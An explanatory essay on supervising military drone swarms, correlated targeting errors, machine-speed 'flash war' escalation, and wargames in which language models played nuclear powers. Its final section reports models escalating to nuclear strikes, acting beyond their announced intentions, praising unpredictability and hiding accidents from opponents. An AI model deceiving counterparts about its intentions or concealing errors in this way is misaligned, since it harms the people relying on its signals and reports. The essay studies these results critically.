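### How many drones can one person supervise?

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give a simple upper limit. Suppose a vehicle can run unattended for time N before its performance becomes unacceptable, and then needs a person's attention for time I. While it runs unattended, the person can attend to N/I other vehicles, so the total is:

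N/I + 1

If a vehicle runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can manage ten.

The answer depends on what counts as acceptable. A stricter standard shortens N, and so does a more complicated environment, because a robot left alone gets into trouble sooner in a cluttered street than in an open field. A claim that one person can control 100 drones therefore means little without a description of what the drones are doing and how well.

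Now suppose that 50 drones each propose a target every ten minutes. That makes 300 proposals an hour, or one every 12 seconds. N and I together add up to ten minutes, so the formula reduces to ten minutes divided by the time for each review:

| Time to review one proposal | Drones per person | People needed for 50 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 50 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 5 |
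| 2 minutes | 5 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 25 |

The officer called B. reported spending twenty seconds on each name from Lavender, checking only that the target was a man. Comparing the drone's video with an independent source would probably take minutes. An army that wanted this check would need ten or more reviewers, which would remove much of the saving in staff.

The 12 seconds per proposal is only an average. If proposals arrived at random and each review took exactly ten seconds, the average proposal would wait about 25 seconds before anyone looked at it, and a moving target might be gone by then. In practice, proposals would cluster more than random arrivals do, because drones in the same area tend to see the same things at the same time. If a convoy set off 20 proposals in a minute, there would be three seconds to review each.

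Operators also lose time whenever they switch between vehicles. Crandall and colleagues point out that a robot's performance can keep falling while its operator works out what it has been doing. An officer who needs five seconds to understand a new image has only seven of the 12 left to judge it.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common versions of the formula overestimate how many robots people manage, partly because operators have to guess how long each robot can safely be left alone. They waste attention if they check a robot too soon and leave it stuck if they wait too long. But *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* concludes from mathematics and simulation that the maximum team is never smaller than the formula's estimate, and can be larger with a good rule for choosing which robot to help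 next. The findings of Perkins and colleagues apply better to a command post, since a scheduling rule cannot help much if the operator misjudges how the robots are doing.

ARI, an American policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exemptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The minimum would stop designers from cutting the time to almost nothing. But the officer with 50 drones already has more than ten seconds and still could not check much.

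### Tests of operators

Swarm designers' answer to this calculation is that nobody should supervise each drone separately. Adams told Oregon State University that in the DARPA project, the commander chose a "play", like a quarterback, and the vehicles worked out the details. Adding more drones to the same play may create little extra work for the commander.

Adams and colleagues tested whether one person could supervise a large robot swarm in November 2021, at a mock town on an Army base in Kentucky. On the main days, one commander in a virtual-reality headset directed 81 to 93 real ground and air vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Of the 12,181 estimates, 3.2 percent counted as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. They concluded that one person can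 supervise a swarm of 100 robots.

This is impressive for a field test with rain, failing equipment and dropped radio links, but several things made the commander's job easier than a soldier's would be. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the program that assigned the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by a team in the same DARPA programme, describes five separate human roles, including an operator, an engineer who monitored the swarm's health and support staff in the field. The two commanders worked together on the largest swarm in Kentucky, which had 140 real and 60 simulated vehicles.

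The workload figure is also less certain because the researchers could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset. For visual workload, they used an average from a model of a different task, so that part of the estimate would not have risen when the commander had far too much to look at.

Most importantly for targeting, printed tags stood in for the enemies and civilians in the mock town. A drone read each tag and looked it up, so the commander never had to decide whether a blurred figure was holding a rifle. The test shows that a trained person can keep about 100 vehicles busy on a mission, but not whether that person would notice a wrong target. If one approval covers a whole play, the person may save time by approving several attacks without looking at each.

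Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested a simpler skill. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and viewers had to report its colour. They were less accurate when the number of drones had risen by eight or more since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same. Changes of two or four made no clear difference to accuracy. Viewers found it a relief when the number fell, but after a small fall they tended to rate the task at least as hard as when they saw the same number of drones after no change.

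A real swarm could grow suddenly when reinforcements arrive or when one operator takes over another's drones, and both are likely during a fight. The study was small, though, and software could easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the number of drones an operator can manage depends on the task.

### When every drone has the same fault

If one drone is often wrong, letting several vote seems an obvious remedy. Suppose that five drones look at a truck, each has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for a missile launcher, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three drones are wrong:

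10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If five drones are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong about 0.9 percent of the time. But drones in a swarm usually run copies of the same software. If a fault in that software causes all their errors, all five will be wrong together, and the majority will still be wrong 10 percent of the time.

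Real swarms probably fall somewhere in between. Drones that view the truck from different sides will not all be fooled by the same shadow, but they may all be fooled if the training pictures never included that kind of truck. In the table, each drone is always wrong 10 percent of the time, and only the share of errors common to all of them changes:

| Share of each drone's errors that all drones make together | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong |
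|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | About 1 in 6 million |
| One in ten | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Half | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Adding drones helps only with errors that the drones don't share. If each drone is wrong 10 percent of the time, and all the drones share one in ten of those errors, even a thousand drones together would still be wrong 1 percent of the time.

Shared faults also mislead the supervisor. If the five drones erred independently, all of them would mistake the truck for a launcher only once in 100,000 times, so an officer who saw five matching reports could reasonably stop checking. With identical faults, all five would make that mistake once in ten times, and their matching reports would be no better evidence than a single report.

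Such faults are most likely when a swarm moves to a new place. ARI gives the example of a program trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse in Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. According to 24 Канал, Scaleout, the company behind the Swedish drone's software, can use new sensor data to adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day. This should reduce errors from unfamiliar scenery. But an update sent to every drone would spread any mistake in it to the whole swarm, and a day leaves little time for testing.

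When drones share information, one drone's error can look like agreement among several. Suppose drone A wrongly reports a launcher to drones B, C and D, and B and C pass the report on to D without naming its source. D now has three reports, all based on A's single observation. If the odds of a launcher being there were even beforehand, and a report is nine times as likely when one is there as when it is not, one report raises the probability to 90 percent. Counting the same observation three times raises it to 99.9 percent. Engineers can prevent this by labelling every report with its origin and counting each observation once, but the labelling must still work when messages are lost and when drones run software from different makers.

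The false track can then attract more drones, which may need less evidence to confirm a launcher because one has already been reported. An enemy can exploit this with decoys. A decoy that fools one copy of a program is likely to fool the others. Human crews fall for decoys too, and armies used dummy tanks long before computers, but two crews may disagree about a suspicious object. A swarm may waste its weapons on the decoy or, worse, treat civilian vehicles that resemble it as targets.

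A mixed swarm would be harder to fool. Some drones could use different sensors, or software that another team had trained on different data, and the display could show the supervisor where the drones disagreed. A mixed swarm would cost more and be harder to maintain, which conflicts with the aim of buying huge numbers of cheap, identical drones.

### Autonomy when the link fails

The best military argument for letting drones choose targets is that the enemy can jam their radio links. ARI, which favours legal limits on autonomy, accepts that autonomy can determine whether a jammed drone continues its mission or becomes useless. If a force requires human approval for every attack, its enemy can stop all of them by jamming the links. Recalling the drones is the cautious choice, but it can leave soldiers on the ground without protection.

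ARI also points out that the same conditions make mistakes most dangerous, because nobody can call the drone back. The commander's information also goes out of date. If ambulances arrive or headquarters adds a building to the no-strike list after the link fails, the drones will not receive that information. A swarm may also split into groups that cannot communicate with each other and have different information about the battlefield. Two groups might attack the same target, or one might continue an attack after the other had identified the target as false.

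Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether a drone that loses contact should return, wait, or carry on with its last orders. The operator who shot down Flight 752 broke a rule against firing without contact. Software would follow such a rule more reliably, unless commanders had switched the rule off to keep the drones useful under jamming.

Some missions need less communication than others. A drone that lost its link could keep flying, take pictures and avoid obstacles, but hold its fire until the link returned. A commander could also approve a particular vehicle as a target before launch and let the drone follow it after the link failed. Both arrangements keep part of the military benefit without letting the drone choose a new target. They would not satisfy a commander who needed to hit targets that nobody had seen before launch.

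### Limits set before launch

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that people can keep control without approving each attack, by limiting where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what. In their view, commanders then exercise their judgement earlier, when they have more time to think. Delegates at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have also discussed this idea. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in service since the 1990s, shows how limits on targets can work. It searches for radars that are transmitting, a much narrower category than "military vehicle".

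The protection the limits give depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a swarm hunts missile launchers and mistakes one civilian truck in 200 for one. In a patch of desert that ten trucks cross in an hour, a one-hour mission has about a 5 percent chance of at least one mistaken attack. On a road near a town with 400 trucks an hour, the commander should expect two mistaken attacks in the same time. Extending the desert mission to six hours raises the chance to about 26 percent. The software is the same in all three cases, and a commander who knew the traffic could make a sensible decision about each.

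The calculation also shows that the commander has to know what traffic is on the road and what the error rate is. An estimate of ten trucks is useless if refugees start using the road. The error rate has to come from tests in similar terrain, and it may be far too low if the enemy disguises launchers as trucks. Limits on one side's swarm also cannot control how an opposing swarm will react, which the next section discusses.

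Limits on the type of target work only if the software identifies targets correctly. A drone restricted to missile launchers can still attack anything its software mislabels as one. Limits on area and time do not depend on recognizing targets, so they still contain the damage when recognition fails, as long as the drone can navigate correctly under jamming.

The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia had a set destination and apparently a target type, propane tanks. It missed the tanks and killed people sheltering nearby. A human pilot could also have missed, but one with a working link might have seen the people and turned the drone away. The limit on target type did not require the drone to check for people.

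## The argument that machine speed could start or widen a war

Even an army that limits what its own swarm does cannot limit how an enemy's swarm responds. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, warns of a "flash war", a form of inadvertent escalation in which two opposing automated systems, each behaving as designed, react to each other faster than commanders can intervene. No known war has begun this way, so the argument rests mostly on a stock-market crash, Cold War theory and a few wargames.

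### Machines reacting to machines

Scharre argues that armed forces may prefer to keep people in charge of decisions, but each fears losing to a faster opponent. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for a podcast, cites a question from Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, about how the United States should respond if its rivals adopt machines that decide badly but faster. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre expects drone swarms to present defenders with more threats than people can respond to. He expects defenders to automate too, so people on both sides will have to trust systems they can't effectively supervise.

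Neither side can test its system against the other's. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for CNAS, Scharre points out that competitors do not share their algorithms, because an enemy who can predict a system can exploit it. The two systems may therefore first interact in a crisis, and if they react badly to each other, the exchange may be over before anyone understands it.

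Whether an exchange of attacks escalates depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose one side's software answers every attack with 0.9 times the force it received, and the other's with 1.3 times. Each full round multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, which makes it almost five times as great after ten rounds. The engineers who chose 0.9 designed a restrained system, but the fight still escalates because they did not know how strongly the other side's software would respond. Ten rounds take less than a minute if each lasts five seconds. If each lasted an hour, somebody would probably notice the pattern and change the orders.

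In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon similarly drove each other's prices up. One kept its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival kept its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. The book's price passed $23 million before a person corrected it.

Software could start or widen a war without controlling any weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a flash war in which the danger comes from decision-support software. In their scenario, the leaders of the United States and China authorise a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

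### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre named the flash war after the "flash crash". On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered (FOW, *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the CFTC, the American futures regulator, recalled that bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day and that sellers were struggling to find buyers (Chilton, *Crash Cart*, 2010). One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion.

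WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, high-frequency trading programs were buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program would raise its sales from 900 to 4,500 a minute. A sale that would normally have taken hours was over in 20 minutes.

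The Chicago exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price stopped falling and began to recover. Some individual shares kept swinging wildly for several minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

People still disagree about what caused the crash. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market using his own software, and the CFTC's head of enforcement said he was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. Scharre thinks that several causes combined and that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Investigators had detailed electronic records of the trading but were still arguing five years later. After a clash between two armed forces, each government would have only its own records and might have only hours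 to decide whether the other side had meant to attack.

### Who can call a halt

Scharre admits that markets differ from war in one important way: "In war, there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". An exchange can stop everybody at once, so no trader loses by stopping first. After 2010, regulators introduced further automatic halts, called circuit breakers, for individual shares. These limit the damage from sudden falls but do not prevent them. On one day in August 2015, they were triggered more than 1,000 times.

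The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version, in which AI-driven systems would automatically restrict their own operations once fighting passed a set intensity. But a force that stops while its enemy continues may lose, and an enemy that learned the threshold could trigger the halt on purpose. A partial halt would be safer. For example, a ship's defences could keep shooting down incoming missiles while any counterattack waited for a person to approve it.

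There is some evidence that restraint can help even if only one side adopts it. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop wargame about encounters between American and Chinese drones. Its players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones even if China rejected the rules, or agreed to them and then broke them. That is plausible in peacetime, when a country loses little by having its drones give way, but much less certain during a battle.

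In other ways, the comparison with automated trading makes war look faster than it is. A trading program can repeat a trade almost instantly, whereas ships take hours to move and launchers run out of missiles. Machine speed matters most where the weapons also act almost instantly, as with cyberattacks, jamming and short-range air defence.

In 2017 NotPetya, a Russian computer worm aimed at Ukraine, spread out of control around the world and caused $10 billion in damage, according to CNAS, but it didn't start a war. Scharre notes that the US military effectively took the Patriot air defense system offline for the rest of the 2003 invasion of Iraq after the system shot down a second friendly aircraft. Commanders could do that because the shootdowns were days apart and no enemy system was reacting to each one.

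### The fear of being struck first

Speed could also push people into starting a war, even if their machines never interact. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Even if both would prefer that the burglar just leave, either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

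Some invented numbers show how this works between countries. Suppose that striking first costs a country 60, being struck while waiting costs it 100, and nothing happens if both sides wait. If the country's leaders put the chance of an attack at p, waiting costs them p × 100 on average. They do better to strike if:

p × 100 > 60, or p > 60%

If faster weapons destroyed more of the enemy's forces before the enemy could use them, and this cut the loss from striking first to 40, the threshold would fall to 40 percent. Leaders no more aggressive than before would then attack on weaker evidence.

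More generally, if F is the cost of striking first, S the cost of being struck and W the cost of mutual waiting, the threshold is (F − W) ÷ (S − W):

| Situation | Striking first (F) | Being struck while waiting (S) | Mutual waiting (W) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Faster weapons make a first strike more effective | 40 | 100 | 0 | 40% |
| Faster enemy weapons leave no time to get bombers off the ground | 60 | 150 | 0 | 40% |
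| Staying on alert is expensive | 60 | 100 | 20 | 50% |
| Enemy submarines would survive and retaliate | 95 | 100 | 0 | 95% |

A false warning raises leaders' estimate of the probability of an attack. Suppose they think an attack is 10 percent likely, then receive a warning that is ten times as likely during an attack as at other times. Their estimate rises to about 53 percent. They strike if their threshold for striking is 40 percent, but wait if it is 60 percent.

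With time to check the warning, leaders could bring p down again. Suppose a second, independent sensor detects nine attacks in ten and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, p falls back to 10 percent. Leaders without time for that check have to decide while p is still 53 percent. Faster weapons can therefore do harm both by lowering the threshold and by removing the minutes in which someone could have shown that the warning was false.

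False information can also distort estimates of losses. If an intelligence program wrongly reports that it has located every enemy launcher, the losses from a first strike look smaller than they would be. A false report that missiles are heading for the capital makes the losses from waiting look larger. Repeated false alarms raise W, because each one sends crews to their aircraft.

Both sides are making this calculation and watching each other. Suppose each side initially sees a 10 percent chance that the other will attack, and each visible preparation by the other triples those odds. The probability rises to 25 percent after one preparation, 50 percent after two and 75 percent after three. At a threshold of 60 percent, the third preparation starts a war, and at 40 percent the second does. Starting bomber engines, as the Strategic Air Command did in June 1980, is one such preparation. If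 software on both sides ordered these measures automatically, the two sides could take all three before their leaders had spoken to each other.

The model allows leaders only two choices, when they can also move forces out of danger, telephone the other side, or wait and retaliate later. Few leaders would start a nuclear war because an estimate had passed 60 percent. The model is more useful for showing which changes make a crisis more dangerous than for predicting when anyone will attack.

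### Hiding and finding

The last row of the table shows the main reason nuclear powers have not acted on this fear. If the enemy could retaliate after any first strike, striking first is nearly as bad as being struck. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that countries confident that their weapons would survive an attack are also less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating their early warning.

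AI could weaken that confidence by making weapons easier to find. Horowitz considers drones that follow mobile missile launchers and sensors that detect submarines in narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. But an attacker would have to track all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved. If a country had 50 launchers and its enemy had a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the enemy would have only about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. Underwater drones are also small, short of power and hard to communicate with.

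*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (January 2026), examines four contests that AI may change: hiding against finding, quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It advises the US military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which subordinates carry out a commander's intent without asking about each step. Deception could help prevent a first strike, since an attacker who cannot tell launchers from decoys cannot expect to destroy every launcher. But it could also feed false information to the other side's warning software.

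The advice on mass and command is less reassuring about the risk of a flash war. ScienceBlog describes one of the report's calculations, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a force of better ones. If a country followed this advice, it would put many more armed machines near those of its rivals, and its forces would ask headquarters less often before acting.

Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND thought AI analysis could convince governments that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable. A government that wrongly believed its submarines could be detected might still plan to launch on warning.

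### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame about machine speed. The scenario was a future in which China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and everyone had autonomous systems. According to Wong in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the question was whether decisions made at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, lists the moves:

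| Move | What followed |
|---|---|
| China declares that it will impose its will on the region; an American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system | Little, because the carrier was not very modern |
| Japan and the United States hold exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous | China only watches |
| China's AI sends one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The American players see no point in it, and the blockade fails |
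| China begins unrestricted submarine operations and uses AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | A Japanese cargo ship with no crew sinks; Japan and the United States send anti-submarine forces |
| China shoots down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft | Japan and the United States sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
| China launches a large missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets | The fleets suffer casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

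The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. Wong said the game was different after the first human deaths.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the moves are better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The Americans could not work out what the one-ship blockade meant, because a machine had chosen it. China may have thought it safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft, but the attacks led its opponents to sink a submarine with people on board. People seem to have made that decision after concluding that China's behaviour was unacceptable, so it is not a good example of machines reacting to each other too fast for anyone to stop them.

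Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, though China did not react when the missile defences became fully autonomous. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. It also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

RAND considered it safest for people to make the decisions and machines to do the fighting, which is roughly how Japan and the United States played. China let machines make many of the decisions and put people on board its vessels. This put the more cautious side at a disadvantage, because China kept the initiative and largely decided when the conflict escalated. A country that saw this result might copy China, which fits Scharre's point about competition.

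RAND calls the study exploratory, and the result of a single game depends heavily on who played. Different players might have stopped at the blockade. Researchers have also run simulated crises with language models as players, as the next section describes.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Uncrewed weapons may also make crises calmer. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by running the same crisis several times with military officers and other security professionals. Teams that lost a drone retaliated less than teams that lost a crewed aircraft. This design suits the question better than RAND's because Lin-Greenberg could compare games that differed only in whether the lost aircraft had a crew.

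A real case suggests the same thing. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets but called them off at the last moment, saying about 150 deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Iranian commander who later explained the shootdown of Flight 752, said Iran could also have hit a crewed American aircraft nearby but chose not to.

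The following December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. Two days later the United States bombed the militia it held responsible, and within a week of the attack it killed General Soleimani. Other events also contributed, including an assault on the American embassy in Baghdad, so the two cases are not fully comparable. The loss of a drone in June also nearly led to an attack on Iran.

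The calming effect depends on a person deciding how to retaliate. Trump could cite the lack of a pilot on board as a reason for restraint, but defensive software that answered any shootdown by firing at the launcher would respond the same way whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew. If the launcher had a crew, an automatic response to the loss of a drone could cause the first deaths.

Governments may also take more risks if their losses would matter less to them. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, used a game-theory model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving a country's prospects of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting and increasing the political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. In a separate test, robotic weapons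 made no significant difference to the Russian public's support for an intervention. Drones could plausibly lead to more small clashes while making each one less likely to grow.

Altmann and Sauer (2017) are more pessimistic in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They draw on the Cold War and the use of remotely controlled weapons to conclude that autonomous weapons would set off an arms race and make crises less stable. The 2019 evidence does not contradict their conclusion, because people still controlled the drone and the response to its loss.

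### Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time

Horowitz argues that software that recognises a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think and reduce the pressure to attack on a false warning. Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would fully automate warning, because they want their systems to work and their leaders want to keep control of escalation. But fear of losing a fast conventional war could push governments towards launching on warning, or towards authorising subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks it is too early for evidence to settle the matter.

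In Bruce Blair's timeline of an American launch decision, the president has seven minutes to deliberate. If software let the warning teams finish three minutes earlier, and officers passed on all the saved time, the president would have ten.

But the extra minutes would come at the start, before ground radars could confirm an attack, and the missiles would not rise above the horizon any sooner with faster software. A president might use the time to question the satellite warning and discover a fault in it, but deciding sooner would mean having less evidence than on Blair's original schedule.

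## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can play a government in a simulated crisis. It reads a description of the situation, writes an assessment, picks an action, and is then told what the other side did. In 2023 the Pentagon was testing five such models on military planning, and academics began running their own games to see whether the models would start wars. Many of the models escalated, some as far as nuclear strikes, but the escalation rates depend heavily on the game's rules and on what the researchers counted.

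In most of these games the model makes the decisions. Armed forces are more likely to use a model as an adviser that summarises reports or suggests options, and the use of Claude within Maven is an early example. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also thought this use was more likely and seemed safer, as long as people did not simply carry out whatever the model proposed.

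### Two early experiments

Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which copies of one language model controlled eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 28 for conventional violence and 60 for nuclear use. They ran ten simulations with each of five models from each of three starting points.

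All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. In the scenario that began without any conflict, only 0.21 percent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but with eight nations acting every day that came to about 1.2 nuclear actions per game. The worst results came from GPT-4-Base. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, and it justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." This version of GPT-4 had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer.

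*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison with people. In a war game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second move, a new AI-enabled American weapon misfired and killed some of the militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated whole teams playing the same game, using players based on the backgrounds of the first 107 experts.

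The models often made the same choices as the human experts, but the newer models resembled them less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while this was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Adding the president's instructions to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though those instructions included avoiding escalation. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another. Their choices also did not differ significantly when the researchers described them all as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths", which makes the models poor stand-ins for a particular foreign leader.

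Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so their escalation rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. Lamparth's experiment is still unusual because people and models played the same game.

### Payne's 21 games

The best-known recent experiment is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

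On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne ranked from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). Limited nuclear use was ranked at 450 and a threat to destroy major cities at 850. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that moved the action one to three steps up the ranking.

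| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the other models | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Action roughly matched the announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | None | One, by choice | Two, both by accident |

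At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Between 200 and 500 on the ladder, its actions went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents had access to this record but still failed to adjust. Gemini was erratic at every level, and its written reasoning described unpredictability as useful. The assigned role may partly explain Gemini's behavior, because Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style.

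GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained and often wrote that it wanted to avoid runaway nuclear escalation. Even when it ordered nuclear strikes, it tried to confine them to military targets. It never chose all-out nuclear war, but accidents twice escalated its choices to that level.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident was told it was accidental. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none of them did, and the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. This failure to disclose accidents is at least as worrying as the choice of weapons, because a model might one day help draft messages in a crisis.

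### Threats counted as use

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games (20 of 21) and strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent (16 of 21). The first figure may be too high because it counts every game in which a side reached 450 or higher on the scale. That includes the actions at 850 and 950, which are threats even though they rank above limited nuclear use. Payne mentions three times when a state threatened strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three different games, and nobody used one later, the share with actual use would be 17 of 21, or 81 percent. Accidents could also have turned some threats into strikes. Nuclear use was clearly common, but the models may have chosen it in fewer than 20 games.

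The deterrence figures have a similar problem. Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), states that opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, but in the paper that figure covers all 268 nuclear-level actions, most of them alerts and lesser threats. For actions at 450 or higher, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent, in another. All three figures support Payne's conclusion that nuclear escalation seldom made the other side back down.

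### What the deadline changed

In nine games the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 17% | 100% |
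| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |

In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would continue to avoid nuclear weapons. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind on territory and ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an attack on cities. Claude, by contrast, won all six games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

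Payne concludes that a model which looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. That seems right, but deadlines may not explain the change in behaviour, because the games with deadlines also used more alarming scenarios. In one, the briefing warned that the enemy might launch within hours and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war came in this scenario, so it was arguably following the briefing. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of deadlines from those of the scenarios. GPT-5.2 reportedly held back in earlier rounds of this scenario in which the deadline was not enforced, but Payne gives no figures for them. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would be an easy way to settle the question.

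Payne's deadline also differs from that of a president who has too little time to check a missile warning. GPT-5.2 had as much time to assess the situation on turn 19 as on turn 1, but its opponent had hardly any turns left to retaliate. Striking at the end of a game may show only that the model understood the game was ending.

The same scenario tests more directly how models handle a warning. In a different game from the one in which Gemini launched, Claude wrote that confidence in the intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps" and that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the nuclear war it was trying to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions. This reasoning resembles Petrov's, although Claude later escalated and won. Researchers could vary how reliable the warning is and check whether the models respond differently.

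### Data about models, not people

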